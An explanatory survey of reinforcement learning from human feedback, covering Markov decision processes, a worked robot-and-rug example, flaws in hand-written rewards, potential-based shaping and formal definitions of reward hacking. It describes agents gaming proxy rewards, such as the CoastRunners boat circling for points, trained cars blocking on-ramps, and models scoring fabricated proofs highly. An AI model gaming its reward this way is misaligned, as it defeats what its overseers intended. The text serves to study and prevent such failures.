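# Learning from Human Feedback: How People Convey Intentions to Agents Without Writing a Reward Function

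## Acting in steps without a given reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number that scores what it has just done, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher numbers. In a video game, the numbers come from the game's score. Most tasks people want a machine to do have no score, and it is hard to write a formula for a well-kept house or a helpful answer. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let people convey what they want more directly, by comparing two attempts, rating one, showing how to do the task, stepping in to correct the agent, or giving an instruction. Human feedback is anything a person says or does that the agent uses as evidence of what people want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the agent on an objective learned from that evidence.

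### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model of acting in steps is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it by six components, $(S, A, P, R, d_0, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of possible states, and $A$ is the set of actions the agent can take. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each step. The distribution $d_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

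*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) works through the small example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The physics of the room determines the transitions, which the thermostat influences but does not control.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state ("heater on below 70, otherwise off"). It may involve chance, in which case $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ in $s$. Acting on a policy produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H)$, where the horizon $H$ is the number of steps. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by the discount:

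$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)$$

If $\gamma = 1$, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. Lowering $\gamma$ below 1 makes earlier rewards count for more and keeps the sum finite even if the task never ends.

The same policy can produce different trajectories on different days, since the environment has its accidents. The probability of any one trajectory is a product of the starting probability, the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

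$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\; \pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\, P(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\; \pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\, P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1) \cdots P(s_H \mid s_{H-1}, a_{H-1})$$

Only the $\pi$ factors are the agent's to change. Its objective is to choose $\pi$ so that the return is as high as possible on average:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[ G(\tau) \right]$$

### A room with a rug

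Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate their theory of feedback with a robot that has to get past a rug on a small grid. In a numerical example of this kind, a robot stands at one side of a room and its owner wants it at the other. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, $-1$ for each step, and a further $-2$ for each rug cell the robot enters. There is no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$.

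| Behaviour | Steps | Rug cells | Reaches goal | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, over the rug | 4 | 2 | yes | 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 |
| Route B, round the rug | 6 | 0 | yes | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |

Route B is the best of these, but that depends on the horizon and the discount as well as on the rewards, so choosing a horizon or discount factor partly decides what the agent should do. If the robot has only five steps, route B doesn't arrive in time, and going over the rug becomes the best policy. If instead $\gamma$ is 0.8, the rug lies under the second and third steps of route A, and the reward of 10 arrives on the last step of either route, then route A returns about −0.7 and route B about −0.4, and the robot does best by staying in its corner.

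Many papers write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R_w(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ describes what happens at a step and $w$ sets how much each feature matters; *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) is a current example. In the room, the features are goal reached, steps taken and rug cells entered, and the weights are $w = (10, -1, -2)$. Route A has feature totals $(1, 4, 2)$ and route B has $(1, 6, 0)$, so their weighted sums are 2 and 4, as before. This form is convenient because the robot only has to learn three numbers to know what its owner wants.

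The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state. Suppose the robot's current policy picks each of the two routes with probability 1/2, and the first step commits the robot to one of them. The policy's expected return from the starting state, $V_\pi(s)$, is 3. The expected return after a first action, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, is 4 if the action sets out on route B and 2 if it sets out on route A. The advantage is $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, which is 1 for setting out on route B and −1 for route A.

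### Taking the reward away

Now suppose nobody gives the robot the 10, the −1 or the −2. It can still have a map of the room, or explore until it has one, and learn that the route across the rug takes four steps and the route round it takes six. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write this situation as a Markov decision process with a blank in place of the reward function. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) calls the same object a "world-model".

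*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that a program can learn an environment's transitions from data but cannot observe a user's reward function, except in some special cases where performance is simple and measurable. The robot may cross the rug a thousand times without observing the reward of −2. The owner has that information, so Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, replace the assumption of a given reward with the assumption that a person has an intention for the task and communicates it.

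The owner's intent is what she wants the robot to do, whether or not she has put it into words. In this example, she wants it to get across quickly and spare the rug. The true reward is the reward function that scores behaviour exactly according to her intent, and its weights here are 10, −1 and −2. The proxy reward is the one used in training. An engineer may have written it, perhaps forgetting the rug, or a program may have fitted it to feedback, but either way it only approximates the true reward. Jeon and colleagues treat even a hand-written reward function as evidence about the reward its writer intended.

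Researchers assume a true reward for the sake of analysis. The owner does not have a −2 in her head, but assuming that number gives researchers a standard for measuring how far a robot has gone wrong. They cannot look up this standard for a real owner and her rug, but they can in some experiments. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games while hiding the score from them, then used the score to grade the result. In most runs, they also replaced the human judge with a program that preferred the higher-scoring clip.

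Is there always a true reward to posit? Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a person's preferences must be like for this to hold. They start from preferences over histories, meaning complete records of what the agent observed and did, and over lotteries between histories. Four of their conditions are the classical ones of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

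- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: the preferences contain no cycles.
- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into two options, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: between a better and a worse outcome, some mixture of the two is exactly as good as any outcome ranked in between.

These four conditions are enough for a utility function over whole histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step needs a fifth condition: putting the same step before two different histories may weaken the preference between them, but may not change it in any other way. The preference must weaken by a factor that depends only on the added step, called the discount. Bowling and colleagues proved that a step-by-step reward function and a discount exist if and only if the preferences meet all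 five conditions.

A reward that depends only on the current step cannot express some ordinary wishes. For example, an owner may forgive the first muddy footprint on the rug and mind only the second. The designer can easily fix this by enlarging the state to record whether there is already a footprint. Incomplete preferences are harder to handle. A person may have no view on how to trade one value against another, which differs from being indifferent between them, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means leaving such goals out. A utility function also leaves out the reasons behind a person's values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) observes that it can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and values being free of flu, but not that she values being vaccinated because she values being free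 of flu.

What a person wants can also change over time. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that and order some. They doubt that there need be a single correct answer about which Alice holds the true reward, though they sometimes argue as if there were because the abstraction is useful. Assuming a single true reward does little harm for one owner, one rug and one afternoon, but the assumption is much weaker for an assistant that talks to someone for years and may change what they want.

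### From a person to a policy

Learning from human feedback has four stages: the person's intent, their feedback, the agent's interpretation of that feedback, and the resulting policy. For example, the owner might want the robot to cross the room and stay off the rug. She watches it try both routes and says that B was better. The program that trains the robot must then infer what this implies about the reward. Route B enters two fewer rug cells than the other route but takes two more steps, so if she judged by those features, she must consider entering a rug cell at least as bad as taking a step. The program then searches for the policy with the highest expected return under a reward that fits what she said.

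The owner's intent can be lost at each of these points. She may not know she minds about the rug until something has walked on it. She may misjudge a route after seeing only half of it. The program may count her silence as approval, and the search may find a way to score well that nobody intended.

In Ibarz and colleagues' set-up, the annotator (the person or program giving the judgements) compared clips of 25 agent steps, about 1.7 seconds each, and chose the one closer to the intended goal. A neural network learned a reward function from these judgements and from an expert player's demonstrations, and the agent then trained on the network's predicted rewards. The annotator then compared new clips, and the cycle repeated. Kaufmann and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as alternating between learning a reward and learning a policy, and they note that the person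 need not be asked for feedback as often as the agent acts. Some methods skip the explicit reward and adjust the policy directly from feedback.

Language models fit a simplified version of this scheme. Lambert describes the prompt as the starting state and the entire answer as the action. A learned reward scores the whole answer and the episode ends after that single step, so discounting has no effect. The policy also starts from a model that has already learned from a great deal of text, whereas the textbook agent starts with random behaviour. Conversations with several turns have a longer horizon.

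### How the names changed

The idea predates its current name. In the 2000s, researchers mostly had people give the rewards themselves. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the first software agent to learn from human reward and punishment was Cobot, which operated in a text-based virtual world where people met online. Isbell and colleagues reported on it in 2001. In 2009 Knox and Stone published TAMER, in which a person repeatedly scores an agent's actions and the agent learns to predict the scores and uses its predictions to choose actions. Such work was also called interactive reinforcement learning. According to *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019), its defining feature is that the agent has no predefined reward function, only a human observer's evaluations.

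Two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. It learns from people's qualitative judgements, typically about which of two behaviours is better, rather than from numbers. Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to deep neural networks in 2017 and kept the older name, although their paper is now the standard citation for the origin of RLHF.

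The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came into use in 2021 and 2022, in work on language models, and at first meant the same thing as preference-based reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues now use it more broadly. They take the older term to cover comparisons and rankings, and RLHF to also include ratings, corrections, advice about actions, natural language and signals that people give unintentionally, though they note that not everyone makes this distinction. Lambert, who writes about language models, uses RLHF more narrowly to mean one way of fitting a model to human preferences, alongside training on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as comparison with a known answer. "RLHF" may therefore mean almost any learning from human feedback or one particular stage in training a chatbot.

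## Why reward functions written by hand miss the intent

Before asking anyone for feedback, engineers usually try to write the reward function themselves. They choose a measurement for each thing that matters and use a weighted sum of the measurements as the reward. Then they train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the weights and train again. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error.

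### From an aim to a formula

An engineer's list of what matters is seldom complete. Suppose the engineer gives the robot 10 for arriving and −1 for each step, but doesn't think of the rug. Route A, over the rug, now returns 6 and route B, round it, returns 4, so a well-trained robot drives over the rug every time. Leaving an item out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driving reward that counts progress towards the destination but ignores the passengers' comfort. A car trained on this reward may learn to accelerate hard and jerkily. The paper's own list for driving has eight items, including collisions, fuel and effects on people outside the car. Passengers, regulators and pedestrians would not all give these items the same weights.

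Many aims also can't be measured directly, so the engineer rewards a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with the aim. Someone who wants traffic to flow might reward the vehicles' mean velocity. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that self-driving cars could raise that number by blocking the on-ramps. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true one.

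Even with a full list and good measurements, the weights can be wrong. If the penalty for each rug cell is $c$, route A returns $6 - 2c$ and route B returns 4, so the robot avoids the rug only if $c$ is above 1. An engineer who remembers the rug but sets $c$ to 0.5 gets the same behaviour as one who forgot it. People find such weights hard to choose. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites a remark by Littman and colleagues about the difficulty of putting a dollar figure on a scuffed wall. Items can also overlap. If a driving reward penalizes both collisions and repairs, it counts the same dent twice.

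An engineer can avoid most of these choices by giving a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. But an agent that starts by acting at random may never reach the goal, and if every attempt scores 0, it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add other rewards to guide the agent toward the goal.

### Hints that change the task

Researchers call such hints reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward over and over.

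The same thing can happen in the room if the engineer adds a reward of 3 for every step that brings the robot closer to the goal. Moving forward onto bare floor and back again loses 2 for the steps and earns 3, so the robot gains 1 each time and does best to go back and forth for most of the time it has. The engineer can fix this by also subtracting 3 for every step that leads further from the goal. The gain and loss then cancel, so going in circles earns nothing.

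Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this cure in a general form. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives every state a number, such as minus three times the distance to the goal. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the added reward is

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along a trajectory, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

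$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^H \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term is zero if the potential is zero wherever an episode can end. In a task that never ends, the term approaches zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the robot started. All trajectories from the same start therefore gain the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

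In the room, the start is four steps from the goal, so its potential is −12 and every behaviour gains 12. Route B starts with a sidestep away from the goal, and its other five steps lead closer to it.

| Behaviour | True return | With 3 for each step closer | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, over the rug | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Route B, round the rug | 4 | 19 | 16 |
| Staying put until time runs out | 0 | 0 | 12 |
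| Ten times to and fro, then route B | −16 | 29 | −4 |

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change other than adding potential-based hints or rescaling the whole reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that even certain kinds of knowledge about the environment's transitions do not widen the choice of safe additions. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent given these hints makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its first estimates of how good each action is. The hints do no lasting harm because later experience can correct bad estimates.

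The guarantee covers only the hint. If the reward underneath leaves out the rug, the robot will still drive over it.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues drew up eight checks for a reward function and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten of the papers closely, mostly with help from their authors.

Thirteen of the 19 rewards clearly contained hints, such as a bonus for keeping to the middle of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. The lane-change penalty also applies when a car moves over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Eight of the 13 rewards came from the closely studied papers, and none of those eight papers described the hints separately from the true reward or discussed whether the hints were safe.

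Another check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer that the car stay parked, but of the nine reward functions for which Knox and colleagues could compute both returns, seven scored the crash higher.

To test the remaining two, they asked how much risk each reward tolerates. They looked for the probability $p$ of a safe arrival at which driving and staying parked score the same:

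$$G(\text{parked}) = p\, G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\, G(\text{crashes})$$

Suppose staying parked scores 0, arriving scores 100 and crashing scores −100. Then $p$ is 1/2, so the car breaks even with one arrival for every crash. If the trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 15 km. To raise the break-even point to one crash every 100,000 km, the designer would have to make the crash penalty about 10,000 times the arrival reward, a ratio few people would choose by intuition.

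Under all nine rewards, driving scored higher than staying parked even at unreasonably high crash rates. Under the most cautious one, this was true for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimated that drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 do.

These figures describe the rewards and are only weak evidence of how the trained cars drove. Knox and colleagues added up the rewards without discounting, while nearly all the papers discounted them in training, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. A designer might also defend a mild crash penalty by arguing that a harsh one would teach an agent that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start training from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

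All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned their rewards by trial and error until they were satisfied with the agent's driving. That may be why Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, since a designer who watches the car go round in circles will change the reward, but subtler faults are harder to see. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from these checks, and considers some of them impractical to do by hand in real traffic. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a numerical measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's, though the measure is only as reliable as the preferences the person gives.

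### Tuning a reward to one learner

A designer who writes a reward function by trial and error can also end up with one suited only to the learning program used in the trials. Booth and colleagues tested this on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, and it can't eat while thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

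In one experiment, researchers trained ten agents on each of 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. When they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked the functions again, the rank correlation between the two lists was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing only the learning rate, which sets how strongly each new experience alters the agent's estimates, gave 0.11. In a smaller test with 107 reward functions and four learning algorithms, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The scores cover the whole of training, so they reflect how fast the agents learned as well as their final behavior. Even so, a designer who finds a good reward function for one set-up learns little about how well it will work in another.

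Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to choose a reward function and an algorithm for the same task. The reward was supposed to work wherever the food and water were, but 53% of the participants chose one that failed when the two were in opposite corners. Almost everyone (97%) added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

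The recordings show how the mistakes arose. One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 to being both. This ranking looks sensible, but the agent maximises the sum of the rewards, and its best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink for the whole episode, collecting 0.3 at each hungry step. Most participants (83%) judged situations one at a time like this, and only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up.

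Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. They counted a participant as overfitting if any reward that person had tried and dropped did much better than the submitted one under at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is easy to fail, so the 53% is more informative. The participants were trained, had only four numbers to choose, and had been told the task's true score.

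### Tasks that no reward can express

The grid task had a correct reward, which was 1 for every step without hunger, but some tasks have none. Abel and colleagues examined how far Sutton's reward hypothesis holds for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They considered three ways to state a task: as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

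For example, suppose a robot crosses a room and comes back, and on each leg it can keep to the left wall or the right. The owner wants it to use a different wall each way to spread the wear on the carpet, and she doesn't mind which comes first. The state records the robot's position and current leg, but not which wall it used on the way out. Let $y_L$ and $y_R$ be the rewards for keeping to the left and right walls on the way back.

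- Left then right must beat left then left. The outward legs are the same, so $y_R > y_L$.
- Right then left must beat right then right. Again the outward legs are the same, so $y_L > y_R$.

No pair of numbers satisfies both. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks both rewards by the same factor.

As with the muddy footprints, the engineer can solve this by enlarging the state, here to record the first wall. Abel and colleagues are wary of taking this too far, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. For small environments, they instead offer efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. The engineer can also keep several scores instead of one. Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that enough separate scores can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from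 degenerate cases. For the carpet, one score could count trips along the left wall and another trips along the right, and the owner could ask for at least one of each.

Some of the counterexamples are less troubling than others. In one, two policies differ only in what they would do in a state that neither reaches, and the task requires one policy to score higher. Bowling and colleagues reply that both policies lead to the same outcomes, so a person who cares only about outcomes has no reason to prefer either. This reply doesn't resolve the carpet case, but that case is easy to fix. In practice, a missing item or a bad weight probably does far more damage than the limits of what a reward can express.

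### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error, but they haven't removed the difficulty. In Eureka, a language model uses a description of the task and the environment's source code to write several reward functions as short programs. Another program trains an agent on each, and the model uses the results to revise the best one. In one round reported in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the task was to press a button with a robot arm, and agents trained on the eight candidate rewards succeeded between 0 and 89% of the time. Rewards found this way typically score far higher on benchmarks than those that people write.

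The same paper compared six such methods on simulated robot tasks and added two of its own, and two of its authors then watched and rated the results. On tasks where a humanoid robot has to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, which the language model doesn't see. The two raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

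The study had only two raters, and both had worked on the paper. But simple policies in the same paper, written by hand to hop backwards or rock on the spot, earned about as much of the reference reward as the trained ones, so the reference reward itself was partly at fault. If a search selects candidates by a score with such flaws, a better search will find the flaws sooner. Some of the methods replace the benchmark score with a model that judges images of the behaviour, but images don't show how hard a robot is pressing.

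A language model can also write the reward without any training runs to learn from. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested this on tasks with a known true reward. They gave the model a very detailed description of the true reward, written by another model that had read its code. They then measured how closely the model's reward and the true reward agreed in ranking behaviour, with 1 for perfect agreement. On a traffic task, the model's reward scored 1.00 when the true reward was just mean velocity, but 0.17 when the true reward traded speed off against safe distances. On an insulin task whose true reward put health risks first, the score was 0.21.

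A language model also used the same descriptions to compare pairs of imagined outcomes, and a program fitted the weights to its answers. This raised the insulin score to 0.84, but the score for the traffic trade-off reached only 0.20. Each average comes from three runs, and the two procedures also differ in how they choose what to measure. Still, the insulin result suggests that a model can judge particular trade-offs well and yet fail to turn the same description into good weights.

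### Where a written reward is good enough

Mean velocity was easy to write down because it was the whole aim. In Booth and colleagues' grid, the true score alone also did well as a reward, ranking first among the 107 reward functions in the smaller test for two of the four algorithms. When success is easy to check, the best reward may be the check alone, as in a verifiable reward for a program that must pass its unit tests.

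A designer can also draft a written reward in an afternoon, and a computer can then use it to score millions of steps without further human input. People can read the formula too, so Knox and colleagues could take a published one, calculate the value it gave a crash, and identify the term responsible. A reward stored in the weights of a neural network still gives a number for each trip, but it is much harder to explain where the number came from.

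A flawed reward may need only a few corrections. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues train an agent on a hand-written reward, then collect preferences between the agent's behaviour and that of an existing policy. They use these preferences to learn a correction to the reward, and they discourage changes where the written reward already agrees with the preferences. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, this method took substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

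Writing a reward function by hand relies on the function being roughly right about most things. Designers usually write one with certain situations in mind, and it can fail in situations they did not picture. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli, et al., 2017) therefore suggests that an agent should treat the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind.

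## What happens when an agent optimises a proxy reward

The reward function that leaves out the rug gives the correct returns for route B and staying put, but gives route A a return of 6 instead of 2. A robot trained on this reward function takes route A, the only one of its three options with the wrong return.

Training also widens the gap between proxy and true return. Suppose the robot starts by picking each route half the time. Its average proxy return is 5 and its average true return is 3, so the proxy overestimates the return by 2. After training, the averages are 6 and 2, and the gap is 4. The gap grows even though the reward function hasn't changed, because the robot now favours the route that the proxy overrates.

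### How training finds the errors

Training searches for policies with a higher proxy return, which is the true return plus an error. A policy can rank high because it does the task well or because the error inflates its proxy return, and training selects for both without distinguishing between them.

Errors that are small everywhere do little damage. If the proxy return of every policy is within $\varepsilon$ of its true return, the policy with the highest proxy return falls at most $2\varepsilon$ short of the best true return, since the proxy return may be $\varepsilon$ too high for the chosen policy and $\varepsilon$ too low for the best one. Serious damage comes from a reward function that is accurate for ordinary behaviour but very wrong for some unusual behaviour. If the rug is an antique and the true penalty is 2,000 per cell, the proxy return for route B is still exactly right, but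 the robot still crosses the rug and its true return is now −3,994.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the same pattern in language models. Early in training, a higher score usually goes with better answers. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of answer that were rare when people built the scoring system, for which the score is less reliable. They add that a flawed scoring system may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score, in which case training tends to favour whichever is easier to produce.

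This is a case of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it to control something. The usual wording today is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is an adage rather than a theorem, and it can't be used to predict how soon or how badly a measure will fail.

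The best-known example in reinforcement learning comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

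DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, like the one that made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle ride in a loop. The reward for hitting targets was not potential-based, so it changed which policy was best. The score may still have been a fair measure of how well humans played, since they hit the targets while trying to finish. OpenAI suggested that very little human feedback on the agent's driving might have stopped it from circling.

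### Two definitions of reward hacking

Reward hacking leaves the true reward lower, and an exact definition has to settle lower than what. Researchers have given two main answers.

Skalse and colleagues compare every policy with every other. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected true return and $\tilde J(\pi)$ for its expected proxy return. The two rewards are hackable, in a given environment and for a given set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

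$$\tilde J(\pi) < \tilde J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) > J(\pi')$$

In the room, switching from route B to route A raises the proxy return from 4 to 6 but lowers the true return from 4 to 2, so the proxy reward, which leaves out the rug, is hackable.

Some incomplete rewards pass this test. In an example from the same paper, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable. Any change that raises the proxy return raises it by at least 1, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1, so the true return cannot fall. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot can switch from cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen to cleaning just the attic, which raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 but lowers the true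 return from 2 to 1.

The first proxy passes only if the robot's policy involves no chance. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. Its proxy return is 0.9 and its true return is 1.9. A second policy always cleans only the attic, so both its returns are 1. Switching to the second policy raises the proxy return but nearly halves the true return.

The same trick works whenever the proxy ties two policies that the true reward ranks differently. Mixing a small chance of some better or worse policy into one of them breaks the tie in the wrong direction without changing the true ranking. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The result also holds for sets containing only policies that are close to the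 best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. If the set is finite, however, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and isn't constant.

By this standard, almost any reward for a narrow task is hackable with respect to everything else its designer cares about. Skalse and colleagues draw that conclusion but warn against relying on it, since a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice. Their definition also counts disagreements between rewards that hardly matter. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but training the robot to wash dishes is very unlikely to reach that policy.

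Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the first definition too strict to be useful and argue that a better one should meet two conditions. First, it should distinguish reasonable proxies from absurd ones. Training on the true reward with its sign reversed would lower the true return, but nobody would call that reward a proxy. Second, it should set a threshold for what counts as hacking, because an agent can get mediocre results after training without hacking the reward.

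They meet both conditions by choosing a reference policy, which they call the base policy. It might be a model of how people usually drive, or a language model before this stage of training. A reward function $\tilde R$ counts as a proxy for $R$ if the two are positively correlated over the steps that the reference policy takes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a) - \tilde m}{\tilde \sigma} \cdot \frac{R(s,a) - m}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0$$

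Here $\tilde m$ and $m$ are the average proxy and true rewards on those steps, and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are their standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The definitions can disagree about the robot. Suppose the reference policy always takes route B. It never touches the rug, so the two rewards agree at every step and their correlation is 1. Training on the proxy then lowers the true return from 4 to 2, which is hacking by either definition. Now suppose the reference policy always takes route A. Training doesn't change the policy, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not count this as hacking, although the reward is still as hackable as before by Skalse and colleagues' definition. Skalse and colleagues' definition is about what could go wrong with a reward, while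 Laidlaw and colleagues' later definition is about whether training made things worse than a policy people already had. The later definition is more useful for judging a particular system, if the reference policy is sensible.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition on five tasks. In each, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the reference policy, and training on the proxy alone lowered the true return.

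| Task | What the proxy leaves out or gets wrong | True return of the reference policy | True return after training on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling some of the cars in traffic | Counts average speed instead of commuting time | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Giving insulin | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of health | −72,600 | −599,000 |
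| Answering prompts with a language model | Uses a small reward model in place of a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes | Pays the robot for standing where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

The returns after training are medians of five runs, and each task has its own scale. The "true" reward in the language-model task was a model's estimate of human preferences, so that row shows two imperfect scores diverging.

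The researchers attributed the losses to behaviour that the reference policy rarely or never showed. In the traffic task, for example, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps by stopping indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do. To test this explanation, the researchers penalised the agent for reaching situations and taking actions that were unusual for the reference policy. With the best penalty strength for each task, the agents achieved a higher true return than the reference policy in all four tasks other than the language model task. However, the researchers chose that strength using the true return, which a designer usually can't measure outside a simulator.

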